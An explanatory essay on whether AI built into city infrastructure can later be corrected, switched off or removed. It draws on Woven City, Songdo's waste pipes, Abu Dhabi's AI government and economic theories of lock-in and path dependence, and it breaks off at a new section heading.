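# Can AI built into a city's infrastructure from the start be rolled back later?

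## What is being built into cities, and what would rolling it back mean?

A smart city is a town or district that uses sensors, data networks and software to help run some of its public services, such as traffic lights, street lighting, water, rubbish collection, policing and permits. Over roughly the last ten years, many cities have added artificial intelligence (AI) to this equipment. AI here means software that learns patterns from data and uses them to recognise objects in camera images, forecast demand or choose an action. Its role varies widely, from counting cars for an engineer who checks the totals once a month to setting the traffic lights itself.

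Some governments and companies install this equipment in greenfield cities, which are cities or districts they build on empty or cleared land, planning all the infrastructure at once. Songdo, built on land reclaimed from the Yellow Sea in South Korea, is a well-known example. Most places have no empty land to start from, so they add the equipment to existing streets. Many Chinese cities, starting with Hangzhou, have done this with city brains, shared AI software that works across many departments.

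Sooner or later, somebody wants to change an AI system built into a city because it makes bad decisions, its supplier goes bankrupt, a new council dislikes the cameras, or something cheaper comes along. Rollback means correcting, overriding, switching off, replacing or removing the system while the service it supports carries on. If a technician stops a traffic-light program by cutting the power, the rollback fails because the junction loses its signals. The same condition applies to water, permits and ambulances. The service may get somewhat worse, as when a simpler timing plan causes longer queues, but it has to keep running.

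### The layers of one junction

A city system consists of layers, and they change at very different speeds. An ordinary traffic junction has all of them.

The bottom layer consists of the ducts under the road, the power supply and the poles. Changing any of these means digging, so a city keeps what it installs for decades. Woven City, the test town that Toyota opened near Mount Fuji in September 2025, has poles that serve as both streetlights and signal posts and "can also host sensors and cameras" (Toyota, 2025). Whoever specifies such a pole decides in advance how much weight it will bear, whether there is power and a data cable at the top, and who may use the spare brackets.

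Cameras and wire loops in the asphalt detect vehicles, and a controller in a roadside cabinet switches the traffic lights. The controller usually has a few stored timing plans and a safety check that stops two crossing streams of traffic from getting a green light at once. Neither the plans nor the check depends on anything outside the cabinet. Crews replace sensors and controllers individually as they wear out.

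A fibre or mobile network connects the cabinet to a control centre and to neighbouring junctions. It feeds the city platform, the shared software that collects data from a city's sensors and departments and passes it to the programs that act on it. Woven City's platform is called Infra Hub. Woven by Toyota (2026), the Toyota software company that helped to develop the town, describes it as a single platform for data on people, infrastructure and mobility. Such a platform lets the signals at a junction respond to a late bus, an approaching ambulance or a closure two streets away.

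The AI models use data from the platform and the cameras. In April 2026 Toyota (2026) announced the Woven City AI Vision Engine, a vision language model, which handles images and text together and can describe in words what a camera shows. The Integrated ANZEN System (*anzen* is Japanese for safety) combines it with one program that predicts how people will move and another that assists drivers. The system analyses images from cameras on vehicles and traffic signals and warns pedestrians and drivers. This layer changes quickly. Woven by Toyota plans a second version of the Vision Engine before the end of 2026, while the poles will stay the same. According to Auto24's *Що тестують у місті майбутнього Toyota Woven City* (2026), the new version will analyse why something happened in the street as well as describe it.

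The next layer consists of the engineers who write timing plans, the operators in the control room, the police officer who can direct traffic by hand, and the procedures that tell each of them when to step in. The final layer is contracts and law, which settle who owns the cabinet, who may keep the footage and how long the supplier must maintain the software. This layer can in theory change fastest, since a council can pass a rule in one evening, but a ten-year maintenance contract may outlast several generations of the model it covers. The order from slow to fast is therefore only a rough guide.

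### Degrees of rollback

Suppose the AI at the junction gives too little green time to a side street with a school on it. The city has six options, ranging roughly from an afternoon's work for an engineer to a construction project.

The lightest form of rollback is to adjust the model while the service keeps running. The supplier retrains it, changes the goal it optimises or puts a limit on it, such as a maximum wait at traffic lights for any approach road. But somebody first has to notice the problem, which requires a log of what the model did and a person who compares it with what happened on the street. The city also needs a saved copy of the earlier version in case the new one is worse and, if the model belongs to a supplier, the right to demand the change.

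Overruling a single decision requires a person with the authority to do it, a control that works, and enough time and information to judge. At a road junction, an operator can hold a green light for a fire engine but doesn't have time to review every choice the software makes, because it makes one every few seconds. Human overruling is much more realistic for slower decisions, such as a fine or a refused permit, provided the person affected can find out that there was a decision to contest.

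To switch the AI off while keeping the service running, a city needs a manual fallback, which is a way for people or simple local equipment to run the service without the automation. The junction's fallback is the set of timing plans stored in its cabinet. If nobody has revised those plans since the AI was installed, they will suit the traffic of that year, and the engineers who could write new ones may have left. A city can't be sure it has a fallback until it has tried switching the AI off.

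To change supplier, a city must get its data out in a form that a competitor can use, along with a description of how the parts connect. It also needs exit terms, the parts of a contract that set how it ends, who removes equipment, who keeps the data and who helps with the handover. CORDIS's *Smart cities vs “locked-in” cities*, an article from the European Commission's research information service, uses street lighting as its example. In a traditional city, a new lighting company replaces the old company's system. Once software runs the lamps, a competitor that does not know the software finds it hard to take over. The city can then link air-quality monitors to the lighting only if the lighting system is open and uses standard procedures. Otherwise it must stay with the old company or pay the new one to start from scratch. The article is some years old and gives no figures, but it notes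 that a city pays much less if it sets the standards when it awards the contract. The switching cost of changing supplier includes disruption, retraining and lost data as well as money. Lock-in occurs when the switching cost is so high that people keep a system they would no longer choose.

Removing the hardware requires crews, road closures, a party that has agreed to pay, and parts that can be separated. On a pole like Woven City's, a crew could presumably unbolt a camera and leave the lamp and the signal working, because the pole only holds the camera. Taking down the pole would leave the junction without its lamp and signal. Residents who object to surveillance may well accept nothing less than removal, since a camera that is switched off looks the same as one that is on, and a later council can turn it on again.

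The last step, deleting the data, is the hardest to check. Copies of the junction's footage may be in the camera, on the platform, in the supplier's cloud, with the police and in backups, so the city needs to list them all and verify that each holder has deleted its copies. A model that a supplier has trained on the footage keeps what it learned after the footage is gone, and the dependable remedy is to retrain it without that footage. Deletion is also the only one of the six steps that the city cannot itself undo, and it can interfere with the others. For example, a city that deletes its traffic history when it leaves one supplier has none to give the next.

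### Built-in and added-on AI

How many of these steps a city can take without breaking the service depends largely on whether the AI is built-in or added-on. AI is built-in when the basic service depends on it, and added-on when the city can remove it and the service still works. A plate reader, a roadside camera that uses AI to read and log the licence plates of passing vehicles, is added-on for traffic control because the lights change without it. It may be built-in for a police force that has come to rely on the logs. If the AI sets the lights and the controllers no longer hold usable timing plans, the AI is built-in. While the AI is working, drivers would not notice any difference between a junction like that and one with a good fallback.

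A city's age does not determine whether its AI is built in or added on. Woven City is new, and its traffic signals coordinate with vehicles across the whole site. But neither Toyota's launch announcement nor its April 2026 announcement describes how the signals behave when that coordination is off, so the signals can't be classified from those announcements. An old city can end up with built-in AI if it closes the offices that used to do the work by hand. This can also happen without anyone deciding on it, if the manual fallback decays while the automation runs.

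The phrase "from day one", common in the publicity for new cities, should be read with care, because the sensors and the network usually come before the AI. The first smart cities were built before modern AI existed. Songdo's builders laid fibre from 2003, but the city formally began to add AI only around 2015 (Al Masri, *Autonomous urban systems in Songdo, Republic of Korea*). Even Woven City launched with its poles and coordinated signals, and Toyota announced the Vision Engine and the Infra Hub seven months later. At NEOM, the vast development that Saudi Arabia planned in its north-western desert, the rules also came first. Ghassemi and Murakami Wood (2026) argue in *Real-Time Is Too Late* that the planners settled the terms of residents' consent, and the city's digital twin (a software copy of the physical place), before any resident arrived.

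AI added to a network that already worked should, in principle, be removable without breaking the network. But removing the model leaves the cameras, cables and platform in place, which makes it cheap to install another model.

### What is going up in 2026

Woven City is the clearest new project, and it is very small. It stands on the site of a former Toyota group factory, and Toyota (2025) puts the first phase at about 50,000 square metres out of an eventual 708,000. News On Japan's *Toyota Futuristic City Begins Recruiting Residents* counted about 100 inhabitants from 50 households in August 2026. Other press reports give about 160 people from 80 households, but that figure includes everyone who takes part in the trials, some of whom come from the surrounding towns, according to Auto24. About 30 trials were in progress in September, including household robots in 11 homes. Builders started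 on the second phase that month, according to iMagazine's *Poligon Toyoty wychodzi poza mury* (2026). It should house about 600 people by the end of November 2028, and 2,000 are planned for the whole town.

Rollback at Woven City is probably about as easy as it will ever be anywhere. Toyota companies run the site, the platform and the model. The first residents were Toyota employees and their families, and the next 25 or so households will come for two years, knowing it is an experiment. A successful switch-off there would prove little about a city whose council rents its systems from a supplier and answers to voters. A smaller step outside the town is more informative. iMagazine reports that, under an agreement with Shizuoka, the surrounding prefecture, devices from the ANZEN system will go into the prefecture's official vehicles before the end of March 2027, so a public authority will have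 to consider how it would stop using them.

In May 2025 two companies announced Aion Sentia, a "cognitive city" platform for Abu Dhabi meant to run transport, energy, health care and education on a single AI engine. Aletihad's *BOLD Technologies, My Aion Inc. partner to launch AI-powered urban infrastructure initiative* (2025) gives the price as $2.5 billion, and Middle East AI News' *Bold Technologies to develop AI cognitive city platform* gives the completion date as 2027. Both figures come from the companies' own announcement. The contract model is build-operate-transfer, in which a private firm builds a system, runs it for a term and then hands it over to the client. What the client can do with the system after that depends heavily on the condition of the system and its documents at the handover, so the exit terms matter from the first day.

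Most of the AI being built into cities, though, is going into places that already exist, and Abu Dhabi's government is doing this on a far larger scale than its private developers or Toyota. The emirate's Department of Government Enablement (2026) is spending AED 13 billion (about $3.5 billion) between 2025 and 2027 to create what it calls the world's first "AI-native" government. The money pays for more than 200 AI systems and for moving all government computing to a sovereign cloud, meaning data centres under the state's control. The UAE Government's *AI enabled digital transformation via PPPP* names Microsoft and the Emirati company Core42 as partners for the cloud, which is to handle more than 11 million digital interactions a day. It gives the aim as automating every government process.

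The department reports its own results and does not define its terms closely. It says its service app, TAMM, has 3.8 million users, resolves 95 per cent of requests through AI and saves more than 36 million visits to government offices a year, or about 100,000 a day. If the AI were turned off, the app could presumably still accept forms, so only some of those visits would return to the counters. But officials would have to process the forms, so whether AI is built into Abu Dhabi's services depends on how many of them could still do that.

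In April 2026 the Dubai Media Office announced that the Dubai International Financial Centre, a business district that has existed for two decades, would embed AI "at the foundational level" of its legal framework, business environment and "physical urban fabric", instead of "piloting AI at the margins". In the terms used above, the district's managers have chosen built-in AI over added-on AI.

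## Why does infrastructure become hard to undo?

Planners of a district with built-in AI have to settle most of the design before anyone lives there. By the time residents can identify its problems, builders have filled the ducts, the staff who used to do the work by hand have moved on, and the supplier's contract still has years to run. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980. He had nuclear power and pollution in mind, but his description closely fits a smart district.

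### Collingridge's dilemma

People can easily change a technology early in its life, but they don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes Collingridge as saying that once the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". Scholars call this the dilemma of control.

While the district is still being designed, planners could limit the wait at the short green light on the school's side street by adding a paragraph to the tender that sets a maximum wait for every approach road. They have no particular reason to add it, because the school has no pupils and the software has no track record. Five years later, any parent can time the wait with a phone, but changing it requires the supplier's agreement, a test of the neighbouring junctions that coordinate with this one, and an engineer who still understands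 how the timing works.

How serious the dilemma is depends partly on whether knowledge arrives late. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) questions the argument's three underlying assumptions, about time, knowledge and power. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, compares the argument with about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds its strongest version too pessimistic. New technologies can do harm in familiar ways. A new kind of factory still burns fuel and leaves waste, and regulators already know the effects of both. Regulators often acted late, after millions of polluting cars were already on the road, but they did catch up.

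By the same reasoning, conflicting green lights are an old danger, and the safety check in the roadside cabinet guards against them whatever software sends the commands. But the article also lists risks that regulators find much harder, including those that depend on how people and institutions respond to an invention and those that come from loosely defined technologies with many uses. A city platform carries both kinds of risk, because nobody can tell from its design which department will ask for the camera feeds years later. So the dilemma is probably mild for the signal controller and severe for the platform and the data on it.

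### How to keep a technology correctable

Collingridge also proposed ways out of the dilemma, but Genus and Stirling complain that writers on responsible innovation constantly refer to the dilemma and rarely engage with the rest of his work. He adopted the philosopher Karl Popper's view that people inevitably make errors, and concluded that they should trust forecasts less and favour technologies whose mistakes they can find and repair cheaply.

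He therefore looked at control cost, his term for the cost of applying a remedy after a decision turns out to be wrong. If nobody can estimate it in advance, the safer option is the one with low fixed costs, because the city loses less by abandoning it. He also valued choices that tolerate error, meaning that people can find and fix a mistake quickly and that the mistaken choice ends up costing little more than the right one would have. A tunnel tolerates error badly, but timing plans stored in a cabinet tolerate it well, since a poor plan delays drivers by a few minutes until an engineer rewrites it.

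He also advised keeping several technical options open and building systems from many small units instead of a few large ones. A city with twenty signal areas that can each run alone can try a new supplier in one of them, and the other nineteen will keep working if the trial fails. A city that runs everything on one inseparable platform has to switch everything at once. But the city with separate areas gives up economies of scale, and it may have to route an ambulance across twenty systems that don't share data.

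Collingridge listed some signs of an inflexible technology: long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, large irrigation schemes, the American space shuttle and high-rise blocks built from prefabricated parts. A greenfield city designed as one integrated system shows all of these signs.

He also described a trap he called the hedging circle. Energy planners feared shortages more than waste, so they assumed demand would grow quickly and built large power stations to meet it. Consumers adjusted to the plentiful supply, demand grew, and the forecast seemed to have been right. Something similar could easily happen with cameras and data storage. If a city installs far more than it needs, just in case, departments will find uses for the spare capacity, and after a few years it will look essential.

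Small units make a system cheaper to change, but they may not make it easier to oversee, and a city needs both. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that civil aviation and nuclear power have good safety records despite their complexity, partly because they have relatively few operators or very standard designs. Competent organisations run them, inspectors know where to look, and lessons from one plant or aircraft reach the others. By analogy, ten thousand cameras owned by shops, landlords and a dozen agencies could be harder to oversee than one police network.

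Genus and Stirling also point out that Collingridge wanted the people affected by a technology to take part in decisions about it, but did not explain how to identify them or how they could prevail over stronger interests. They add that his preference for small steps fits badly with problems that need large, rapid change, such as climate change. For example, a city that has promised to cut traffic emissions within ten years can't test changes one junction at a time.

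### Increasing returns

In the 1980s, economists worked out one way in which a technology becomes entrenched, called increasing returns. Each user makes the product more attractive to the next, because the makers learn to build it better or because users gain from having the same thing as other people. Many other things cost more as they become popular, as hydroelectric power does when engineers use up the good dam sites.

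The economist W. Brian Arthur published the best-known model of how this happens in 1989, having set out its logic in 1983 in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*. Suppose that two platforms, A and B, are on sale, and that cities buy one after another. Half of the cities prefer A, which is worth 10 to them when nobody else has it, while B is worth 8. The other half value B at 10 and A at 8. These payoffs come from Puffert's *Path Dependence*. Each earlier buyer of a platform adds 1 to its worth, because there are more trained engineers to hire and more add-on programs to choose from.

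Suppose cities choose between two platforms, A and B. A platform is worth 10 to a city that prefers it and 8 to a city that doesn't, plus 1 for each city that has already bought it. At first, each city buys the platform it prefers. Once A has six buyers and B has four, a city that prefers B values both equally, since A is worth 8 + 6 = 14 and B is worth 10 + 4 = 14. If A gains one more buyer, the next city that prefers B will value A at 15 and B at 14, so it will buy A. Every later city will do the same, because each purchase widens A's lead.

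The winner depends on the order in which the cities buy. If that order is random, and a city facing a tie follows its leaning, each purchase is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one until one platform is three ahead, which takes nine purchases on average. Each platform starts with an even chance of winning, but if the first city leans towards A, A's chance rises to two-thirds. The speed depends on how much each buyer adds to a platform's value. In Puffert's table each buyer adds only a tenth of a point, so a platform must lead by more than 20 to tip the market. The same arithmetic gives an average of 441 purchases, so weak increasing returns leave plenty of time to change course.

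Once the market has tipped toward one technology, small inducements no longer win buyers for its rival. If each buyer adds 1 to a technology's value, a city that initially values B at 2 more than A will value A at 1 more than B when A leads by three buyers, and at 28 more when A leads by thirty. A government that wanted to revive B would have to make up that difference, which grows with every sale of A. Arthur adds that a subsidy big enough to work may tip the market the other way and drive A out.

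In that example neither platform is better for everyone, but Arthur also described a case in which all buyers agree and still end up with the worse technology. A is worth 10 to the first buyer and gains 1 with every ten sales, while B is worth only 4 but gains 3. Either would be worth 13 after thirty sales, but after ninety B would be worth 31 and A only 19. The first buyer chooses A because it is worth more at the start. Each sale then makes A more valuable, so later buyers choose it too, and B never gets the sales that would make it the better choice.

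Arthur deliberately simplified his model by assuming that buyers can't wait, that they ignore what later buyers will do, and that nobody owns or promotes either technology. He also noted that two technologies can share a market if the gains from extra users level off, which seems likely for at least some city software.

If a city's traffic department already has its data on a platform, the police have a reason to join it, and then so does the fire service. The process can also reverse. When one police force leaves a shared network of plate readers, the logs become less useful to the forces that stay.

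### Was the keyboard a mistake?

The standard example of lock-in is the typewriter keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, describes how Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the letters on his machine to stop its typebars from jamming. Remington, the arms maker, took over manufacture in 1873. By the start of the 1880s, the United States had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines, engineers were finding ways to eliminate the jams, and rival makers sold more sensible layouts. But when touch typing appeared in the late 1880s, its teachers used Remington's layout. Offices bought QWERTY machines because trained typists could use them, which gave new typists a reason to learn QWERTY. Between 1895 and 1905, the main rivals began offering QWERTY as well.

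David argued that the industry had settled on the wrong system. His most striking evidence was a US Navy experiment from the 1940s, in which typists retrained on August Dvorak's keyboard gained enough speed to repay the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis later found a copy of the study and, as they recount in *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996), it was poor evidence. The experimenters retrained 14 typists on Dvorak and 18 on QWERTY, but measured the two groups differently, which cut the QWERTY group's apparent progress by almost half or more. Dvorak owned the patent, and according to one professor he had run the experiment himself.

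The Dvorak keyboard's remaining advantage over QWERTY is small. Puffert reports that Liebowitz and Margolis cite studies putting it at 2 to 6 per cent, and that the ergonomics expert Donald Norman estimates about 10 per cent. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, goes further and finds that keyboards in the QWERTY family were highly efficient adaptations to their users' needs. QWERTY is therefore good evidence that an early accident can persist for more than a century, but weak evidence that it did much damage.

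In economics, path dependence means that an outcome depends on the order of earlier events as well as on present conditions. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, sort it into three degrees. In first-degree cases, an early choice persists and does no harm. In second-degree cases, people come to regret the choice, but they could not have known better when they made it, or changing it now would cost more than it is worth. In third-degree cases, people don't take a better option even though they know or could know about it and it is worth its full cost.

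Only a third-degree case is a correctable error, and Liebowitz and Margolis expect such cases to be rare because anyone who spots one can make money by fixing it. The owner of technology B in Arthur's second example could sell at a loss to the first buyers and recover the money from later ones. Liebowitz and Margolis make the same argument about land, where an owner who expects a site to thrive can offer the first firms cheap leases and earn the money back when others follow.

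A greenfield city comes close to this case. One developer controls the land, chooses all the systems and profits if they work well together, so it doesn't need to coordinate separate buyers who choose one after another. Arthur's model therefore explains little about choices inside such a city. But the developer can't know in advance how people will use the place, which is the problem Collingridge described, and it may have sold its interest by the time anyone finds out.

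The objection is weaker for ordinary councils. Liebowitz and Margolis (1998) limit their finding in *Path Dependence* to private markets and acknowledge that economists know less about other settings. A council makes no profit from correcting an error, and the officials who chose a system may prefer not to look for errors in it.

*Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'* (David, 2000) gives David's fullest reply to his critics, who see no error in keeping a bad system if escaping it would cost more than it would gain. David objects that the early choice created part of that cost, and that a more careful choice might have avoided it. His example is the software that threatened to malfunction in the year 2000. Programmers spent large sums repairing the programs they had, when different programs and data formats might have been trivial to change. David thought governments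 should try to keep options open for longer than impatient buyers would like, until people know more about the consequences, rather than pick the winning technology.

Liebowitz and Margolis's position is closer to David's than the tone of their exchange suggests. When a city keeps a flawed system because removing it would cost more than the flaw, Liebowitz and Margolis can reasonably call keeping it efficient, even though David can reasonably regret the decision to adopt it. David's point is more useful to an official drafting a tender, who can still influence the cost of removal.

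### What is different about cities

Puffert calls the durability of equipment the least interesting source of path dependence, since old equipment eventually wears out. But a city almost never replaces everything at once. More than half of the world's railway routes have a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches because George Stephenson had used it on coal tramways near Newcastle. None of the early gauge-specific equipment is still in service, and many engineers would now prefer a wider gauge, but any new wheels or track have to fit the equipment already in use. Spain's gauge still differs from the rest of Europe's because converting it would cost an estimated $5 billion.

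City systems have standards that new equipment must fit, such as the bracket on a pole, the connector in a cabinet and the format in which cameras send their data. Any of these could outlast the devices that use it. A city that replaces its cameras every seven years may therefore feel free to change its system, even though each new camera has to fit a platform it chose decades earlier.

Unrelated services also share the same space under a street. One duct may hold the camera's cable, a streetlight's power supply and a hospital's data link. Removing the camera's cable requires the other owners' consent and a road closure that affects everyone. It often makes sense to wait until someone else has to dig, which may not happen for many years.

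Split ownership also makes infrastructure harder to undo, and the best evidence for this comes from British coal wagons. Until after the Second World War, the railways hauled coal in small, antiquated wagons that the economist Thorstein Veblen had mocked in 1915. According to Puffert, the historian Peter Scott estimates that modern wagons would have cut the relevant operating costs by about 56 per cent and earned society a return of about 24 per cent. But collieries and other firms owned many of the old wagons, and the railways had to carry them at set rates or pay compensation. The railways would also have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone, which happened only after the government had nationalised both the railways and the mines. The historian Van Vleck defends the old wagons as a cheap way to deliver small loads, though Scott found that few customers benefited from this.

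A smart street can have several owners. A utility may own the poles, a telecoms firm the fibre, a supplier the cameras and the police the logs. One owner would pay for removal while another benefited, and none of them can remove the whole system alone.

Staff habits also make infrastructure hard to undo. *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?* (David, 1994) compares an organisation's information channels and codes to long-lived equipment. Control room staff who have used one platform for ten years have their own shorthand, a sense of which alarms matter and shift patterns to match, some of which would be useless on a new platform. Typewriter makers adapted to typists because changing keyboards cost less than retraining typists. A new supplier can also adapt to staff by imitating the old system's screens, but it can't restore skills they have lost, such as writing a timing plan by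 hand.

Finally, some groups come to have a stake in keeping a system. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how such groups form around a technology and obstruct later efforts to control it. The historian Thomas Hughes called the wider process momentum. His 1983 study of electricity supply, *Networks of Power*, showed how a large system draws in utilities, manufacturers, engineers, investors and regulators, who then push it further in the same direction through their training, money and careers. He thought such systems could still change direction, but only under a strong outside force.

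Anique Hommels, a Dutch scholar of technology, applied similar ideas to cities in *Unbuilding Cities* (2005). Her cases were a shopping complex in Utrecht, a motorway through Maastricht and the Bijlmermeer, a high-rise estate in Amsterdam. She argued that these places were hard to change partly because of their physical structure, but also because planners and residents had fixed ideas about them, many other things depended on each structure, and planning traditions had outlived their original reasons. The Bijlmermeer's owners demolished many of its flats only after long disputes. If a developer has sold homes in an "AI city", removing the AI would also mean telling the buyers that what they paid for is gone.

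### What a way out is worth

A city can spend money up front to make a system easier to remove later, but it needs some idea of how much to spend. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that ordinary calculations understate the cost of an irreversible decision because they leave out the lost chance to act on what the decision-maker learns later. Economists call the value of keeping that chance "option value". David connects this to lock-in, arguing that the more an early commitment restricts later choices, the more it is worth spending to be better informed before making it.

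Suppose a city is about to build a camera and traffic system that may turn out to have one serious flaw. In an integrated build, where every part depends on the others, undoing the system later would cost an illustrative $90 million, and living with the flaw would cost $60 million. If the flaw appears, the city therefore keeps the system and bears the $60 million cost. An outsider who saw that nobody had ever tried to remove the system might wrongly conclude that the city was satisfied with it.

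In a modular build, crews can take the parts out separately. It costs 12 more at the start, but if the flaw appears, the city pays 20 to undo the build instead of the 60 the flaw would cost in an integrated one. If *p* is the chance of a flaw, the expected extra cost is 60*p* for the integrated build and 12 + 20*p* for the modular one. These are equal when 40*p* = 12, or *p* = 30 per cent.

| Chance of a flaw | Integrated build | Modular build |
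|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 12 | 16 |
| 30 per cent | 18 | 18 |
| 40 per cent | 24 | 20 |

The 90 isn't used in these calculations, so the city would still live with the flaw if that number were 61 or 900. The modular build is worth buying because its removal cost is well below the harm.

The benefit also depends on deciding after the flaw has appeared. With a 40 per cent chance of the flaw, the average harm is 24. If the city had to decide at the outset whether to undo the system, undoing it would cost 12 + 20 = 32, more than the average harm, and the modular build would look like a waste of money. Because the city can wait and undo the system only if the flaw appears, the expected cost is 20. Arrow, Fisher and Henry identified this gain.

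The example does not discount future costs. If the flaw takes ten years to appear and the city discounts at 4 per cent a year, the break-even chance rises from 30 to about 44 per cent. The example also assumes that the city notices the flaw and acts on it. If that happens only half of the time, the break-even chance rises from 30 to 60 per cent, so modular equipment may not be worth the extra cost for a city that pays nobody to check how it performs. The modular system might also work less well from day to day. On the other hand, parts that come out separately can pay for themselves more than once, for instance when a supplier fails or a cheaper one appears.

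Nobody knows the true chance of a flaw, especially for a system that no city has run for long. But officials may find it easier to judge whether the chance of a serious flaw is above or below 30% than to predict what the flaw will be.

The calculations also treat the city as a single payer. In a greenfield district, the developer pays the extra 12 at the start, while residents and a later council pay the 60. A developer that expects to sell before the flaw appears has no financial reason to choose the modular build, however likely the flaw is, unless buyers or a regulator insist on it.

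## What has Songdo been able to change since it was built?

Songdo was one of the first cities designed around digital networks. Its oldest parts were built about twenty years ago, which is enough time to learn which of the original decisions people could change. It stands on reclaimed land in Incheon, the port city west of Seoul. In 2003 the South Korean government made it part of the Incheon Free Economic Zone, along with the districts of Cheongna and Yeongjong, to attract foreign companies. The Incheon Free Economic Zone Authority (the Authority) manages all three.

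Private companies own the 600-hectare business district at the centre. Mullins (2017), in *The Ubiquitous-Eco-City of Songdo*, puts the shares at 60 per cent for the American developer Gale International, 30 per cent for the Korean steel company POSCO and 9 per cent for Morgan Stanley. The companies planned a "U-City" (ubiquitous city), the Korean term for a place where everything connects to a network. Builders laid fibre and installed shared heating and cooling, street lights that respond to foot traffic, and pipes that suck rubbish out of buildings. Staff in the Authority's operations centre monitor cameras and traffic.

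Cisco, the American maker of network equipment, played a smaller part in Songdo than foreign coverage often suggested. *South Korea's Smart Cities and the K-AI City Planning Challenge* (Kim, 2026), drawing on a 2024 study of the project's politics and finances, reports that Gale and POSCO's joint company chose a Korean firm, LG CNS, as a major technology partner, and that a company called Songdo U-Life oversaw the networked services. Cisco arrived later, and Mullins describes its Smart+Connected programme as a framework for marketing the city from 2009. Cisco has since left the city software business. In December 2020 the Wall Street Journal reported that it would stop selling Kinetic for Cities, its platform for running city services. The decision applied to cities everywhere and probably made little difference to Songdo's own systems.

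Songdo's managers first had to change whom they were building for. They had planned for foreign companies and their staff, but after the 2008 financial crisis much less foreign money arrived than they expected, so they turned to middle-class Koreans. By then, according to Mullins, much of the networked infrastructure was already under construction. Developers filled empty plots with ordinary apartment blocks that were not part of Cisco's programme. The new residents wanted childcare, private tuition schools and informal food markets, but the plan did not provide for the markets. Many people also commuted by car, so the city shrank its bike lanes to widen the roads.

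The official projection stayed at 253,000 residents and 300,000 daytime commuters after the crisis. Al Masri gives the resident target as 300,000, which may be the commuter figure, and acknowledges that Songdo struggled to reach it. By either count, the city filled up more slowly than planned, and crews had to size and bury its pipes before anyone knew it would.

### How the waste pipes work

Mullins calls the waste system perhaps the most extreme example of inflexibility in Songdo's infrastructure. It works like a very large vacuum cleaner. According to IBS, a South Korean research institute, a resident taps a keycard on a hatch and drops in a bag, which falls into a storage space. When fans start up at a collection station elsewhere in the city, a valve opens and the rush of air carries the bags through a pipe to the station. Other valves close off unused branches. The station separates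 the rubbish from the air and sends it for treatment.

The waste-collection equipment extends into the apartment buildings. *송도 4공구 1, 2단지 쓰레기관로 수송 설비공사* (2006), an article in a Korean trade magazine, describes its installation in two complexes in Songdo's Zone 4. The contract was worth 8.13 billion won for 1,778 homes, or about 4.6 million won per home, and covered only the hatches, valves and pipes inside the complexes. The Authority was responsible for the pipes in the street and the collection station, so from the beginning no single owner could have replaced the whole system.

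Each floor had two hatches beside the lift, one for food waste and one for other burnable rubbish. According to *송도4공구 1,2단지 쓰레기관로수송설비공사* (2007), the two kinds of waste dropped through separate vertical pipes and then shared a single horizontal one. South Korean cities treat food waste separately, but the wet food waste presumably mixed with the other rubbish in the shared pipe after residents had sorted it.

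To correct this, crews would have to lay a second pipe next to the first under the streets. The buildings would need fairly little work because their vertical pipes are already separate. It would be cheaper to keep food waste out of the pipe, seal half of the hatches and collect the food waste by truck, but the system would then no longer do everything it was built to do.

In May 2020 the older network had 53.6 km of pipe in Zones 1 to 5 and 7, with seven collection stations above ground, and it gathered about 35 tonnes of waste a day, according to Park, in *Incheon Songdo 8th District Household Waste Automatic Collection Facility Construction Begins*. The network is starting to age. Incheon Metropolitan City announced in *2025-11-07 8am voice news* (2025) that Yeonsu-gu, the local government, would send robots with cameras through all 20.7 km of pipe under Zones 1 and 2 by March 2026. Yeonsu-gu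 planned to repair any worn or broken sections in the second half of the year, but did not propose to replace the network.

Other South Korean cities have reached the same stage. In 2023 the city of Yongin, south of Seoul, set out to improve a similar system in its Heungdeok district because the ageing equipment smelled. About 11,000 households use the system, according to Asia Economy's *Yongin-si Improves Aging Waste Collection Facilities in Heungdeok District*. Yongin had taken it over from the Korea Land and Housing Corporation (LH), a state developer, so the city had to deal with the smell from equipment it had not built.

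### A different system for the newer zones

Songdo has changed its waste system only in areas where it had not yet built one. In May 2022 Yeonsu-gu began operating a separate network in Zones 6 and 8, with two stations and 12.7 km of pipe. The network cost 47.5 billion won (about $37 million at the time) and can handle 26.45 tonnes a day, according to Park's *Incheon Songdo 6·8 District Automated Collection Facility Fully Operational*. The Authority designed it to avoid the problems of the older single-pipe system. It takes only burnable general waste, while trucks collect food waste door to door for a fee based on weight.

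The new waste pipe network was delayed when people living near the planned station in Zone 8 objected that it would smell. The Authority tried to move the station to a park in Zone 9, but the institution that owned the land refused. After two years and seven months the Authority went back to the original site and put the station underground. Meanwhile people had moved into their apartments, but the hatches in their buildings stayed shut and trucks collected all the waste. When the pipes opened, Yeonsu-gu ran both systems side by side for ten days and then stopped collecting general waste by truck.

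So these zones had a working manual fallback for years, though only because construction ran late. Part of it remains, since trucks still collect the food waste. If the pipes failed tomorrow, the local government could expand that service by adding trucks, crews and places to leave the bags. The older zones are harder to judge because they have relied on pipes for much longer, and a tower block designed around hatches on every floor may have nowhere to store a day's rubbish.

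Burying the station allowed Yeonsu-gu to use the land above it, at first for a playground and green space. On 4 December 2026 it opened a five-storey culture centre there, with a café, a library, a concert hall and a lounge for listening to vinyl records. The centre cost 14.1 billion won, according to the Korean reporter 조 (2026) in *기피시설에서 주민 편익시설로…송도문화마루 개관*. Residents who once fought the station now have a reason to like the site. But anyone who wants to rebuild or remove the station will have to work beneath the centre, which adds to the switching cost even though the pipes haven't changed.

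### The network next door that never ran

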